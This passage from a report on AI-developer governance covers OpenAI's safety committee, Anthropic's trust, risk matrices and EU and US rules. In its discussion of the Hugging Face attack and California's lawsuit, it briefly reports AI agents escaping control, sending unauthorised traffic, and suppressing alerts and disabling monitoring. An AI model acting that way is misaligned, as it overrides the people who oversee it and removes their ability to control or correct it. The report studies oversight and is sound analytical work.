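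Under California's more detailed agreement with OpenAI, the committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. This power is valuable because it lets the committee act when a threshold is too weak. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, relays TechCrunch's report that the committee has the final say on releasing models such as Astra. It is hard to tell how the committee uses this authority. In late 2025, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

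The committee is also less separate from the business than its position suggests. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and Delaware's condition allows most other directors to sit on both. A committee member who sits on both boards might approve a revenue plan that depends on a spring launch, then have to decide whether to delay that launch.

In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, to its board and to the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the Foundation and the company, but the Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. The difference matters for Delaware's condition, because Christiano and Kolter are the two directors it requires. The Foundation appointed Christiano about seven weeks before the deadline.

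The Hugging Face attack raised the question of what the committee had been doing. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general covered the decisions around the attack, such as how to supervise an untested model and how soon to resume training after a partial repair. By mid-September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. The committee may have objected in private, approved the decisions or never heard about them, and each would require a different reform.

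### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, as an outside check on the whole board. The trust elects a majority of the directors, and that majority can dismiss the chief executive or tell him to delay a model, but the trustees can't order a delay themselves.

Electing directors is a slow way to influence a release. If the trustees learned that a model was dangerous days before its release, they would have to persuade the directors already in office, so their choice of directors matters a great deal. Their early choices included Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Both know how to run a technology company, which is useful for supervising one, but neither is an AI safety researcher. Dario Amodei also sits on the board and knows much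 more about the models than most directors could.

The trust can use its newer powers over Risk Reports more quickly, although the founders and employees could still overrule it. The trustees can demand an external review to get a second opinion without replacing anyone.

### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Directors of the large technology companies divide their attention between AI and many other subjects. Microsoft's board assigns responsibility for AI most clearly. Its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees the company's policies on responsible AI, among other things.

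For years, Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee oversaw the company's major risks. In 2024, Alphabet's board opposed a shareholder proposal to add AI to that committee's charter. The following year, Alphabet agreed to settle a shareholder lawsuit over competition law by creating a separate risk and compliance committee. Meta has an Audit and Risk Oversight Committee, as well as a privacy committee required by a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Neither Alphabet's new committee nor Meta's privacy committee was set up for AI.

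xAI, which became part of SpaceX in early 2026, has made the least information available, so outsiders have little basis for saying which directors, if any, have AI risk as an assigned duty.

Some activist investors think existing committees can't monitor AI properly and want boards to set up dedicated ones, according to Intelligize's *Government, Industry Hustling to Keep Up With AI*. A dedicated committee would have more time for AI. If a committee meets four times a year for three hours and divides its time equally among six subjects, AI gets two hours a year, whereas a dedicated committee would give it twelve. But more time would not protect directors from a controlling shareholder. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI's parent company, so either could replace an independent director who objected to a release he wanted.

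### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had unusually strong formal authority. It was the board of the nonprofit that controlled the business, and investors could not vote to remove the directors. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within five days they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four left the board.

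The directors had lacked information from the start. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Directors who suspect that an executive is withholding facts will struggle to prove it, because the executive controls most of the evidence. OpenAI's directors also explained very little to staff and the public, so Altman's supporters could easily portray the dismissal as arbitrary.

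Employees had strong reasons to take Sam Altman's side. Many admired him, and his dismissal put at risk a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86bn. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had committed about $13bn to OpenAI and offered to hire them. Even Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed. The directors still had the legal right to refuse to reinstate Altman, but they might have been left in charge of a company with almost no staff while its former employees built the same models elsewhere.

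The directors' formal authority did have some effect. They obtained an independent review, and Altman stayed off the board until March 2024. They might have done better with written evidence, a prepared successor and a public explanation. WilmerHale, the law firm that carried out the review, found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, so the episode is better evidence about boards' power than about how they judge dangerous models.

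The committee's current power to halt a release is easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because employees can wait out a two-month delay without having to choose sides, as they would over a dismissal. Even so, if executives and staff strongly opposed a delay, the committee would need evidence that it could show them.

### Can part-time directors judge technical risk?

Sceptics can point out that a board committee has little time for AI safety. If five members each spend 60 hours a year on it, their total is 300 hours, about two months' work for one full-time employee, on a subject that occupies hundreds of researchers. If the committee meets quarterly, an event can also begin and end between meetings. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, lasted about two and a half days.

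Directors also depend on executives, who may not know the facts and so could misinform the board even when they are honest. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, notes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California also points to OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

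The case for part-time directors is that they don't need to repeat the tests, just as bank directors don't value complex financial products themselves. Part-time directors can ask who disagreed with a recommendation, who designed the test and what result would have stopped the release. In the earlier release example, the researchers who built the filter also wrote the requests used to test it. A director with no knowledge of hacking could have discovered this by asking who designed the test. A layperson would find it much harder to decide whether a filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests is good enough.

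Expert directors can help there. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop a standard method of training models on human feedback, and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He stresses these are subjective estimates. A director with such views is unlikely to accept a reassuring summary without question.

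Expertise doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, and another expert might read the same evidence and put the risk far lower. Experts also tend to have other ties to the industry. Christiano kept his role as an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and has to stay out of the center's work on OpenAI and on model evaluations generally. His presence on the committee doesn't prove that it works. He writes that his appointment is not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

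A committee could also hire its own staff. Two full-time analysts would add about 3,600 hours a year, twelve times as many as the five directors spend in the example. They could read internal incident records, request further tests and tell the directors which parts of a long report deserve attention. They would be most useful if the committee appointed them and controlled their budget. A developer with a good internal audit team might not need the analysts, since that team already reports to the board.

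Giving directors direct access to outside evaluators would cost even less. Audit committees commonly meet external auditors without management present, and a safety committee could do the same with METR or Apollo. Trade secrets are a weak reason to keep findings from the company's own directors, so evaluators could show the committee evidence they had to leave out of their public reports.

Directors also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They deny leaking information to the press and say they acted within the company's norms. Balesni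 had talked to board members and executives about his work with outside groups, and believed that senior people supported it.

The letter gives only one side of the dispute, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. Fear could still make directors much less likely to hear about problems. If ten engineers know about a problem and each independently has a 20% chance of telling the board, the chance that at least one does is 89%. If fear lowers each engineer's chance to 2%, the chance that the board hears from any of them falls to 18%.

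### Board action since the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that asks each to have an independent board committee that receives reports from internal and external auditors (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI already had a committee that roughly fits this description. The accord could lead companies that leave AI to a general audit or policy committee to create a new committee, or only to add to the existing committee's duties.

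The most visible steps since then have come from management. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its November agreements with outside evaluators to the accord. Mowshowitz finds the link plausible but is concerned that the announcement did not mention Altman's earlier promise. The agreements address the accord's request for outside assessment, but they give little indication of whether directors will question the evaluators or act on their findings.

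State officials are again scrutinizing OpenAI's governance. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware's Department of Justice sent the company an investigative subpoena a year after approving its restructuring. According to the Economic Security Project, campaigners have asked California's attorney general to examine, before OpenAI goes public, whether the Foundation provides independent oversight. California's lawsuit names both the Foundation and the company, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory faces the same challenge and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

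A court has yet to decide these allegations. If the figure of 80 is right, it matters a great deal how many of those incidents reached the Safety and Security Committee, and how soon. OpenAI could publish how many reached the committee, how often the committee met evaluators alone, and how many decisions it changed, without revealing anything useful to a competitor or a hacker.

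## Can risk registers and risk matrices cope with catastrophic risks?

A board committee that meets four times a year can't read every test result, so it usually works from a summary. The summary often begins as a risk register, a list of known risks and what the company is doing about each. Staff then place the risks on a coloured grid, called a risk matrix, to show directors which ones need their attention. Even when the register describes a catastrophic risk well, the matrix can rank it below a routine outage.

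### One register entry

Campos and colleagues suggest recording each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, the indicators that track it and a plan of action. Ziosi and colleagues would add the assumptions behind the entry, the way the company identified the risk and a history of changes, so that an auditor can retrace the reasoning. The developer in the earlier release example, whose filter had slipped to 91%, might write this entry (the probabilities are invented):

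| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Criminals use the model to attack widely used software |
| Who bears the loss | Mostly businesses and the public; the company through lawsuits and lost customers |
| Owner | Head of product |
| Causes | The model finds software flaws well; users get around the filter; a thief copies the weights |
| Tolerance | At most a 1% chance per year of attacks that cost over $500m |
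| Risk indicator and threshold | Share of 200 hacking tasks solved; threshold 60%, latest result 66% |
| Controls | Filter on harmful requests, identity checks on users, restricted access to weights |
| Control indicator and threshold | Share of harmful requests blocked; threshold 95%, latest result 91% |
| Estimated chance per year | 4% without controls; 1.5% now; 0.8% with the filter at 95% (experts' range 0.2% to 3%) |
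| Assumptions | Attackers have no copy of the weights; five outside experts supplied the estimates |
| Action | Hold the release; safety team repairs the filter by 20 November; risk team retests it by 27 November |
| Next review | 1 December, or after any change to the model or filter |

With this entry, the head of product knows what to fix and by when, and an auditor can check whether it was fixed. Without the row on who bears the loss, staff may record only what the company itself could lose.

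A register covers only the risks that somebody has thought of. Public databases of AI incidents help a little, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that they rely on voluntary reports and so favour events that attracted publicity. Campos and colleagues therefore want testers to search each model for dangers without a fixed list. Their example is a model that can read very long documents, which might become dangerous through material a user supplies even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. An older register could easily have missed this risk.

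### Appetite, tolerance and thresholds

Risk appetite is a broad statement of the risk a company will accept. The developer might accept some misuse in order to sell a model that programs well. Risk tolerance sets a limit, here a 1% chance per year of attacks that cost over $500m. A threshold is a measured value that triggers action, such as solving 60% of the hacking tasks. The company needs thresholds because testers can count solved tasks but can't directly observe a 1% yearly chance.

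In the release example, crossing the risk threshold meant that the developer had to meet the control threshold. Campos and colleagues link both thresholds to the tolerance, so that any two of the three values determine the third. With the tolerance fixed at 1%, a model that solves more tasks needs a better filter. If the filter stays at 91%, the developer can stay within its tolerance only by keeping the model less capable. In their own fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, requires a specified level of security. They want developers that can't reach the required control level to pause development.

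They also describe the tolerance as a budget. A developer that accepts a 1% yearly chance of disaster could allocate 0.6 percentage points to hacking and 0.4 to everything else. If a model's stronger coding ability raised the risk from hacking, less of the budget would remain for other dangerous abilities.

Regulators in some industries set such limits themselves. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Operators normally have to reduce risks between these figures as far as is reasonably practicable. Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had explicitly set a tolerance of this kind, and SaferAI later gave developers low scores on this point.

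Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is typical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a model as having High capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. A model that reaches High must have safeguards. This resembles the if-then pair in the register entry, but neither definition includes a yearly probability of harm, so an outsider can't calculate how good the safeguards have to be. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise defines its threshold for harmful manipulation with words such as "substantially" and "severe scale", without a number.

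One advantage of verbal thresholds is that they let a company act on a suspicion. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability in its model Astra, and it placed Astra at that level in September. It did not first have to agree on the probability of a disaster. But experts can easily disagree about whether a pathway to harm is "unprecedented", and the company decides who is right.

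Some developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the baseline may be the company's own previous model instead of a competitor's, and that this baseline changes over time. If each new model adds 10% to the risk of the last, each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high. Comparing each model with a fixed risk tolerance would reveal the increase.

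### How a matrix scores risk

A risk matrix, or heat map, sorts each risk by likelihood and by impact. Many companies number the categories and multiply them. One version might use these scales:

| Score | Likelihood per year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare: below 1% | Negligible: below $1m |
| 2 | Unlikely: 1% to 10% | Minor: $1m to $10m |
| 3 | Possible: 10% to 50% | Moderate: $10m to $100m |
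| 4 | Likely: 50% to 90% | Major: $100m to $1bn |
| 5 | Almost certain: above 90% | Catastrophic: above $1bn |

Green cells usually mean that the risk is acceptable, yellow that staff should monitor it, and red that they must reduce it. Here are three risks that an AI developer might score:

| Risk | Chance per year | Loss | Matrix score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use the model to shut down power grids | 0.5% | $500bn | 1 × 5 = 5 | $2.5bn |
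| A thief steals millions of customers' records | 0.9% | $1.5bn | 1 × 5 = 5 | $13.5m |
| The company's service fails for a week | 12% | $110m | 3 × 4 = 12 | $13.2m |

The outage scores more than twice as high as the grid attack, although its expected loss is about 190 times smaller. The grid attack and the data theft score the same because the top impact category has no upper limit, so $1.5bn and $500bn both count as catastrophic.

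The matrix is just as poor a guide to spending, because it can hide the benefit of a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of the grid attack, to 0.25%. It would save an expected $1.25bn a year, but the attack would still score 5 because it was already in the lowest likelihood category.

Multiplying the scores is also a problem because they are ranks, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists several ways to number the same five categories, and the choice can change which risk comes first. With the scales above, an unlikely catastrophe scores 2 × 5 = 10, below a possible major loss at 3 × 4 = 12. If the company numbers the impacts 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, the catastrophe scores 2 × 16 = 32, above the major loss at 3 × 8 = 24.

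### What Cox proved, and under what conditions

The best-known critique of risk matrices, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly selected pairs of hazards. Many of the other pairs get the same rating, so the matrix leaves them unranked rather than ranking them wrongly. The risks in a real register aren't a random sample, so a matrix could do much better for a company with a few very different risks.

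Cox also showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper repeats an example from Cox and colleagues that uses a US military standard. One tank leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the 10-pound leak ranks first because it gets a higher severity rating. The one-ounce leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

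Reversals are most common when frequent risks tend to be small and severe risks tend to be rare. Cox found that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", because it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random. For example, a four-cell matrix might score likelihood and impact from 0 to 1 and split each scale at 0.5. If the two scores always add up to 0.75, a risk with likelihood 0.65 and impact 0.10 falls in a "medium" cell, and its size is 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.065. A risk with likelihood 0.40 and impact 0.35 falls in the "low" cell, but its size is 0.14. Every "low" risk in this example is larger than every "medium" one, so the matrix gets each such comparison wrong, whereas tossing a coin would get half of them right on average.

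This pattern is common among AI risks, since minor misuse happens daily and a catastrophe may never happen. But not every matrix is worse than chance. If likelihood and impact are unrelated, a well-designed matrix can still reliably separate its highest category from its lowest.

Cox worked out what such a design requires. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three conditions, which assume that risk equals likelihood times impact:

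- Every red risk must be larger than every green one.
- A small increase in likelihood and impact must not turn a green risk straight into a red one.
- Equal risks should get equal colours, at least in the red and green cells.

Together, these conditions leave only one way to colour a three-colour matrix with three or four rows and columns. All cells in the lowest likelihood row and the lowest impact column have to be green.

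This result is awkward for catastrophic risks. A rare catastrophe sits in the lowest likelihood row, so it has to be green in a consistent matrix. That row covers everything from just under 1% down to almost zero, including catastrophes so unlikely that their expected loss is tiny, such as an asteroid strike on the head office. A company could colour the cell red because of the grid attack, but it would then treat the asteroid strike as urgent too.

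Practitioners often break these rules without noticing. A review in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* found that most of the oil-industry papers examined had inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

### The case for keeping the matrix

Defenders of the matrix value it mainly as a way to start a discussion. In a workshop, the head of security might call theft of the model weights "rare" while an engineer calls it "possible". They would then have to explain why, and the engineer might mention nine software accounts that nobody reviews, a discovery that matters much more than the final score. A matrix is also quick to explain, and people can use it when they have almost no data.

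Defenders add that critics often choose badly designed matrices as examples. This is partly fair, because the four-cell matrix above is cruder than anything a large company would normally use, and another category for losses above $100bn would separate the grid attack from the data theft. But more categories can't remove the errors completely, because rectangular cells can't exactly match curved lines of equal risk.

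After a talk described in Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, oil engineers raised the argument about communication with Bratvold, a critic of matrices. He answered that matrices lead people into the wrong conversation. In the workshop, the group could spend an hour debating whether a risk scores 3 or 4 and never ask what would reduce it. A good chair can prevent this, but can't prevent the reversed rankings that appear once the scores reach the board.

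Cox recommended using risk matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgements behind them, whereas Krisper wants companies to abandon matrices. Cox's position seems more sensible for workshops. In reports to the board, an AI developer could take every potentially catastrophic risk off the heat map, whatever its likelihood, and analyse it separately.

Others have tried to improve the matrix. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), describes a ten-level version for AI by Wisakanto and colleagues, in which the bands span orders of magnitude. This would put harms of $1.5bn and $500bn in different bands. But if each cell covers a tenfold range of likelihood and a tenfold range of harm, two risks in the same cell can still differ up to a hundredfold in expected harm.

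*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a more consistent method for public hazard warnings, based on probability forecasts. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against what happens. An AI developer that adopted the method would first need to estimate probabilities, which many people use a matrix to avoid doing.

### Scenario models and exceedance curves

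A scenario model describes, step by step, how a danger would lead to harm. Nuclear engineers use two kinds of diagram for this. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the failures that could cause it, while an event tree starts from one failure and follows what could happen next. Even without numbers, a scenario model can reveal a step that many attacks depend on, so that one safeguard there would block them all.

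Murray, Barrett and colleagues add numbers. For cyberattacks, they multiply four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $5m. The yearly damage is $100m. Now suppose AI brings in 20% more groups, lets each make 50% more attempts, raises the success rate to 3% and increases the damage per success by 20%. The yearly damage rises to $324m, although no single change looks dramatic. A company that tested only whether AI makes attacks more successful would miss more than half of the increase.

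An attack has to get through every step, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If an attack has four steps and each works 40% of the time, it succeeds 2.6% of the time. If AI raises the success rate of each step to 50%, the attack succeeds 6.3% of the time.

An exceedance curve combines the results of several such models. It gives the chance that the year's losses will exceed each possible amount. If the three risks in the earlier table are independent, some points on their combined curve are:

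| Losses exceed | Chance per year | A limit the board might set |
|---|---|---|
| $100m | 13% | 20% |
| $1bn | 1.4% | 2% |
| $100bn | 0.5% | 0.01% |

The board would see immediately that smaller losses are within its limits but that the chance of a loss above $100bn is 50 times too high. The curve also shows the difference between risks with the same expected loss, such as a certain loss of $2.5bn every year and a 1-in-200 chance of losing $500bn. Society could probably absorb the first much more easily.

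### Quantified models of AI misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt so far. The researchers modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated the damage with and without AI. To connect the models to test results, they asked experts questions of the form "if an AI can solve this hacking task, how much more often will this step succeed?"

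Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached gave estimates for one model, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. A computer repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges and combined them to produce a range of possible damage instead of a single figure.

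This is slow, since one risk model can require 50 estimates from each expert, so the team also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the team combined the estimates, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high using the humans' estimates as using the simulated experts'.

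In seven of the nine models, the best AI of October 2025 increased the estimated damage. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because humans estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine. The other estimates were simulated, though an expert checked them for implausible values. Some of the human answers were also odd, with one person giving a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI and another giving the same answer for easy and hard tasks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and AI has improved since the study.

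The models can still help people see why they disagree. If two experts call a risk "high", they may not notice that one expects many more attackers and the other expects more damaging attacks. Separate numbers for each factor make the difference obvious, and researchers can then look for evidence on that factor. Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts that damage will grow tenfold and real losses barely change, something in it is probably wrong.

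### Are invented numbers worse than none?

Critics object that a precise-looking number can make a guess seem like a measurement. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this false precision, especially when companies use scores to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate money. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four factors in the cyberattack formula is three times too high, the result is 81 times too high. A later section describes a bank whose model badly understated its risk, even though banks had far more data than AI developers have.

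But a matrix still requires a guess. Anyone who rates the grid attack "rare" on the scale above is claiming that its chance is below 1%, without saying how far below or how sure they are. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers report a verbal rating, a matrix or a probability distribution.

The harm from using an invented number depends on what the company uses it for. Even a poor estimate may be good enough for ranking risks. The grid attack's expected loss would fall below the outage's only if the chance of the attack were below about 0.0026%, rather than the estimated 0.5%. Even if an expert had overestimated that chance by a factor of 100, the grid attack would still deserve more attention than the outage.

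It is much harder to justify using the same kind of estimate to show that a risk is acceptable. In the register entry, the experts' best estimate with a repaired filter is 0.8%, just within the 1% tolerance, but their range runs from 0.2% to 3%. A developer that reports only the 0.8% could release the model and claim that the risk is within its tolerance. If it uses the 3% instead, it has to improve its safeguards further or find better evidence. The EU code is closer to the second approach, because it requires a safety margin for uncertain tests and for safeguards that might fail.

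Some harms don't fit any of these methods well. It is hard to put a dollar figure on discrimination or lost trust in elections, and adding them to the cost of cyberattacks would give a nearly meaningless total. For harms that are hard to measure, Campos and colleagues would describe the outcome in words and limit only its probability, for example by setting a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This avoids the need for a dollar figure, but someone still has to estimate the probability.

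## Which internal structures do laws and public commitments require?

A developer can usually drop a risk committee or an audit team when it becomes inconvenient. The EU and several US states have begun to limit this, and in September 2026 six companies made a similar voluntary commitment to the White House. The EU's rules describe the internal roles in the most detail.

### Commitment 8 of the EU code

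The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may follow the code to show that they meet the Act, or show it in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Meta declined to sign in July 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

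Commitment 8 of the code's Safety and Security chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. The text, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, hardly needs translating into the language of the three lines:

| Responsibility | Who should hold it | Three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| "Oversight" | A board committee or another suitable independent body | The board |
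| "Ownership" | Executives in charge of research or products, and the managers below them | First line |
| "Support and monitoring" | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products | Second line |
| "Assurance" | A chief audit executive or similar, backed by internal audit "or equivalent" | Third line |

A company that fills all four roles this way, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. It can also choose a different arrangement and defend it. The duty itself is looser than the table suggests, since companies allocate the responsibilities to suit their structure and have to involve internal auditors only "if available". A developer without an audit function would lose the presumption but would not automatically break the code. Small companies can meet lighter requirements, for example by giving oversight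 to one director instead of a committee.

The code is stricter about the second line than the Institute of Internal Auditors, which since 2020 has let companies combine operating and risk roles. Under the code, the monitoring executive "must not also be responsible" for activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was also its chief science officer. If Anthropic relies on that officer for monitoring, it may have to give the job to somebody else or defend combining the two roles.

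The code is weaker on internal audit. Commitment 8 does not give the board the right to hire and fire the chief audit executive, or give auditors unrestricted access to records. A company could therefore appoint an auditor who depends on the chief executive and still show an internal audit function on its organisation chart.

The most important difference from the usual three lines model is that the code requires all four role-holders to deal with harm to the public, so a company can't comply by managing only its own losses. But each company still writes the criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. It has to describe and justify these criteria in its safety framework, which gives the regulator a basis for disputing them.

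Commitment 8 also covers resources and culture. Boards and executives must check whether people with risk duties get enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team complained about roughly the same promise, although the code sets no minimum. Possible signs of a healthy culture listed in the code include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

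Signatories disclose more to the regulator than to the public. By the time they release a model, they give a report on it to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, redacted only where national security law requires it. They can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the office thinks they are acting in good faith and they send an interim version. They publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove commercial secrets.

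They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, or within two days if their model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The deadline is counted from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. A company with poor monitoring can therefore report later than one that notices at once. OpenAI, for example, needed about two months to understand its agents' first unauthorised traffic.

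### What the AI Office can do, and has done

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50bn, the limit is €1.5bn.

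According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office's first tool of choice is technical "compliance dialogues", and it keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents GPAI providers before the regulator. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, and the office opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the August requests covered how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor those models after release.

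In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could go further and, in extreme cases, recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore".

On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about how many incidents there had been, which models caused them, which affected Europe and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said investigations were possible. She added that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that Brussels still lacked the overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She believes the companies themselves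 sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had at that point only asked for information, and had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. It also described doubt about whether the Act covers the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If the courts disagree, the Act would not cover some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development. The code covers a model's whole life, including development, but it is voluntary.

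Staffing is another limit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The chairs of the chapter's drafting group assumed its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it. The same staff would then have far less time for each model.

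### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, but most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500m.

SB 53 requires these large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages the dangers of using its own models internally. It must also describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company does all this. The law does not require any particular office, so a developer could meet the governance requirement with a risk committee, a single executive or something else.

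SB 53 is more specific about how employees can report dangers. A large developer must give them an anonymous way to do so, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director the employee has accused. This gives directors some information that has not passed through the chief executive, but a quarterly schedule is too slow for a release that is days away.

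A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before releasing it. The developer must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1m per violation from a large developer, including for failing to follow its own framework.

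New York's RAISE Act follows much of California's approach and takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report any incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have made each developer designate senior staff responsible for compliance. This was closer to Commitment 8, though it did not require developers to keep those staff out of research.

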